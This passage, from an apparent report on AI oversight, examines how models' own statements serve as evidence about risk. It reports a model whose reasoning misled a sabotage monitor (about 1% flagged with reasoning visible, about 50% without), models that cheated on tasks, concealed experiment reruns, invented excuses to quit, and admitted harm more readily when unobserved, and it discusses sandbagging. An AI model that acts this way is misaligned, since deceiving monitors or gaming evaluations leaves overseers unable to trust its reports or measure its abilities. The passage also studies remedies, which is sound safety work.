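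This suggests the model had enough information to doubt its explanation, but not that it was lying. Measurements of its internal states gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it represented internally. When questioned afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if it was told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give the model's account of its reasoning, and about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

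The explanation also misled an AI monitor. Anthropic ran the records of three incidents through a monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

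Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed another incident, which involved an unreleased research model. The model's reasoning identified the harm, but the monitor did not flag the commands or their results, possibly because the harm was hard to see from them alone. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would have caught both incidents but would probably also produce more false alarms, since a model's reasoning often gives a good explanation for an action that looks suspicious.

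### Models' statements as evidence about risk

AI companies also have to judge what their models can do when they decide whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a review could help if it found a gap in the argument, because people could check the objection. Claude's approval would be much weaker evidence, since a model with a hidden ability or an unnoticed bias could approve the argument too. The main argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this claim could be wrong.

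Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

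If the case for low risk depends on a model's limited ability, it depends on measuring that ability correctly, and cheating makes this harder. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheats. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and hides the weakness that led it to cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

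Asking people about a model's ability is not always better. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had much wider access to unpublished data when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. Its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

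A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues expect overconfidence to reveal such a model, so training models to predict their failures may make hidden abilities harder to detect, even though it may also help an overseer find weaknesses.

### Getting failures reported

One remedy is to ask the model to report its failures separately from its work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of where it had failed to comply with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and rewarded the answer separately, so admitting a shortcut didn't reduce the answer's reward. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training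 made the confessions modestly more honest. The method suits cases like the concealed reruns, which the models had recognized as misleading, but it can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't noticed.

Developers can also train a model to accept failure while it works. Anthropic took tasks it already used in training, added a legitimate obstacle that made them impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. To test a broader set of these exercises, Anthropic used them to further train a partly trained version of Mythos 5. An AI grader then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 before the additional training, 2.8 after it, and 4.1 for the released version of Mythos 5.

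Anthropic had left these exercises out of the released model's training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, although that version also added a penalty for unnecessary questions. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness. Still, a model rewarded for stopping could learn to stop too early, and Mythos 5 already invented excuses to give up. Pairing each impossible task with a solvable version, as the *AgentAbstain* test did, would show whether training had made the model stop too early.

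Independent graders can catch failures that a model doesn't notice or report, but they need the right evidence. The subagent that reviewed papers for Kirgis and colleagues saw only the finished text, so it could criticize a weak argument but could not have discovered that an agent had repeated an experiment until it got a good score. Epoch AI's researchers found the reruns because they examined how the agents had worked. Graders also have to avoid making the same errors as the model. In Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems, having the judge write its own answer first reduced this problem far more than adding judges did. That method is hard to use in open-ended research, where the judge would have to do the whole project to produce its own answer.

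An overseer can also ask someone other than the agent to predict whether it will succeed. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The collaborators knew how the agents would work but not which research questions they would get. One skipped some of the survey questions.

| Question about the agents | Forecast | Result |
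|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Would the agents find anything of interest to the original authors? | 60% chance (median) | Yes, minor findings |
| Would they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would they get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| Would they cherry-pick their results? | 7 of 11 said yes | No significant sign of it |

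The collaborators were right to expect shortcuts and to doubt that the papers would be accepted, but most of them underestimated the agents' engineering and the agents' honesty about results. The collaborators also had little confidence in their forecasts. The survey covered only two projects, so it can't show whether people predict an agent's success better than the agent does.

Past results are a better basis for prediction when there are enough of them. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, past results helped a program choose among software repairs, but agents had already attempted each repair many times. An open-ended research project may have no earlier attempts to learn from.
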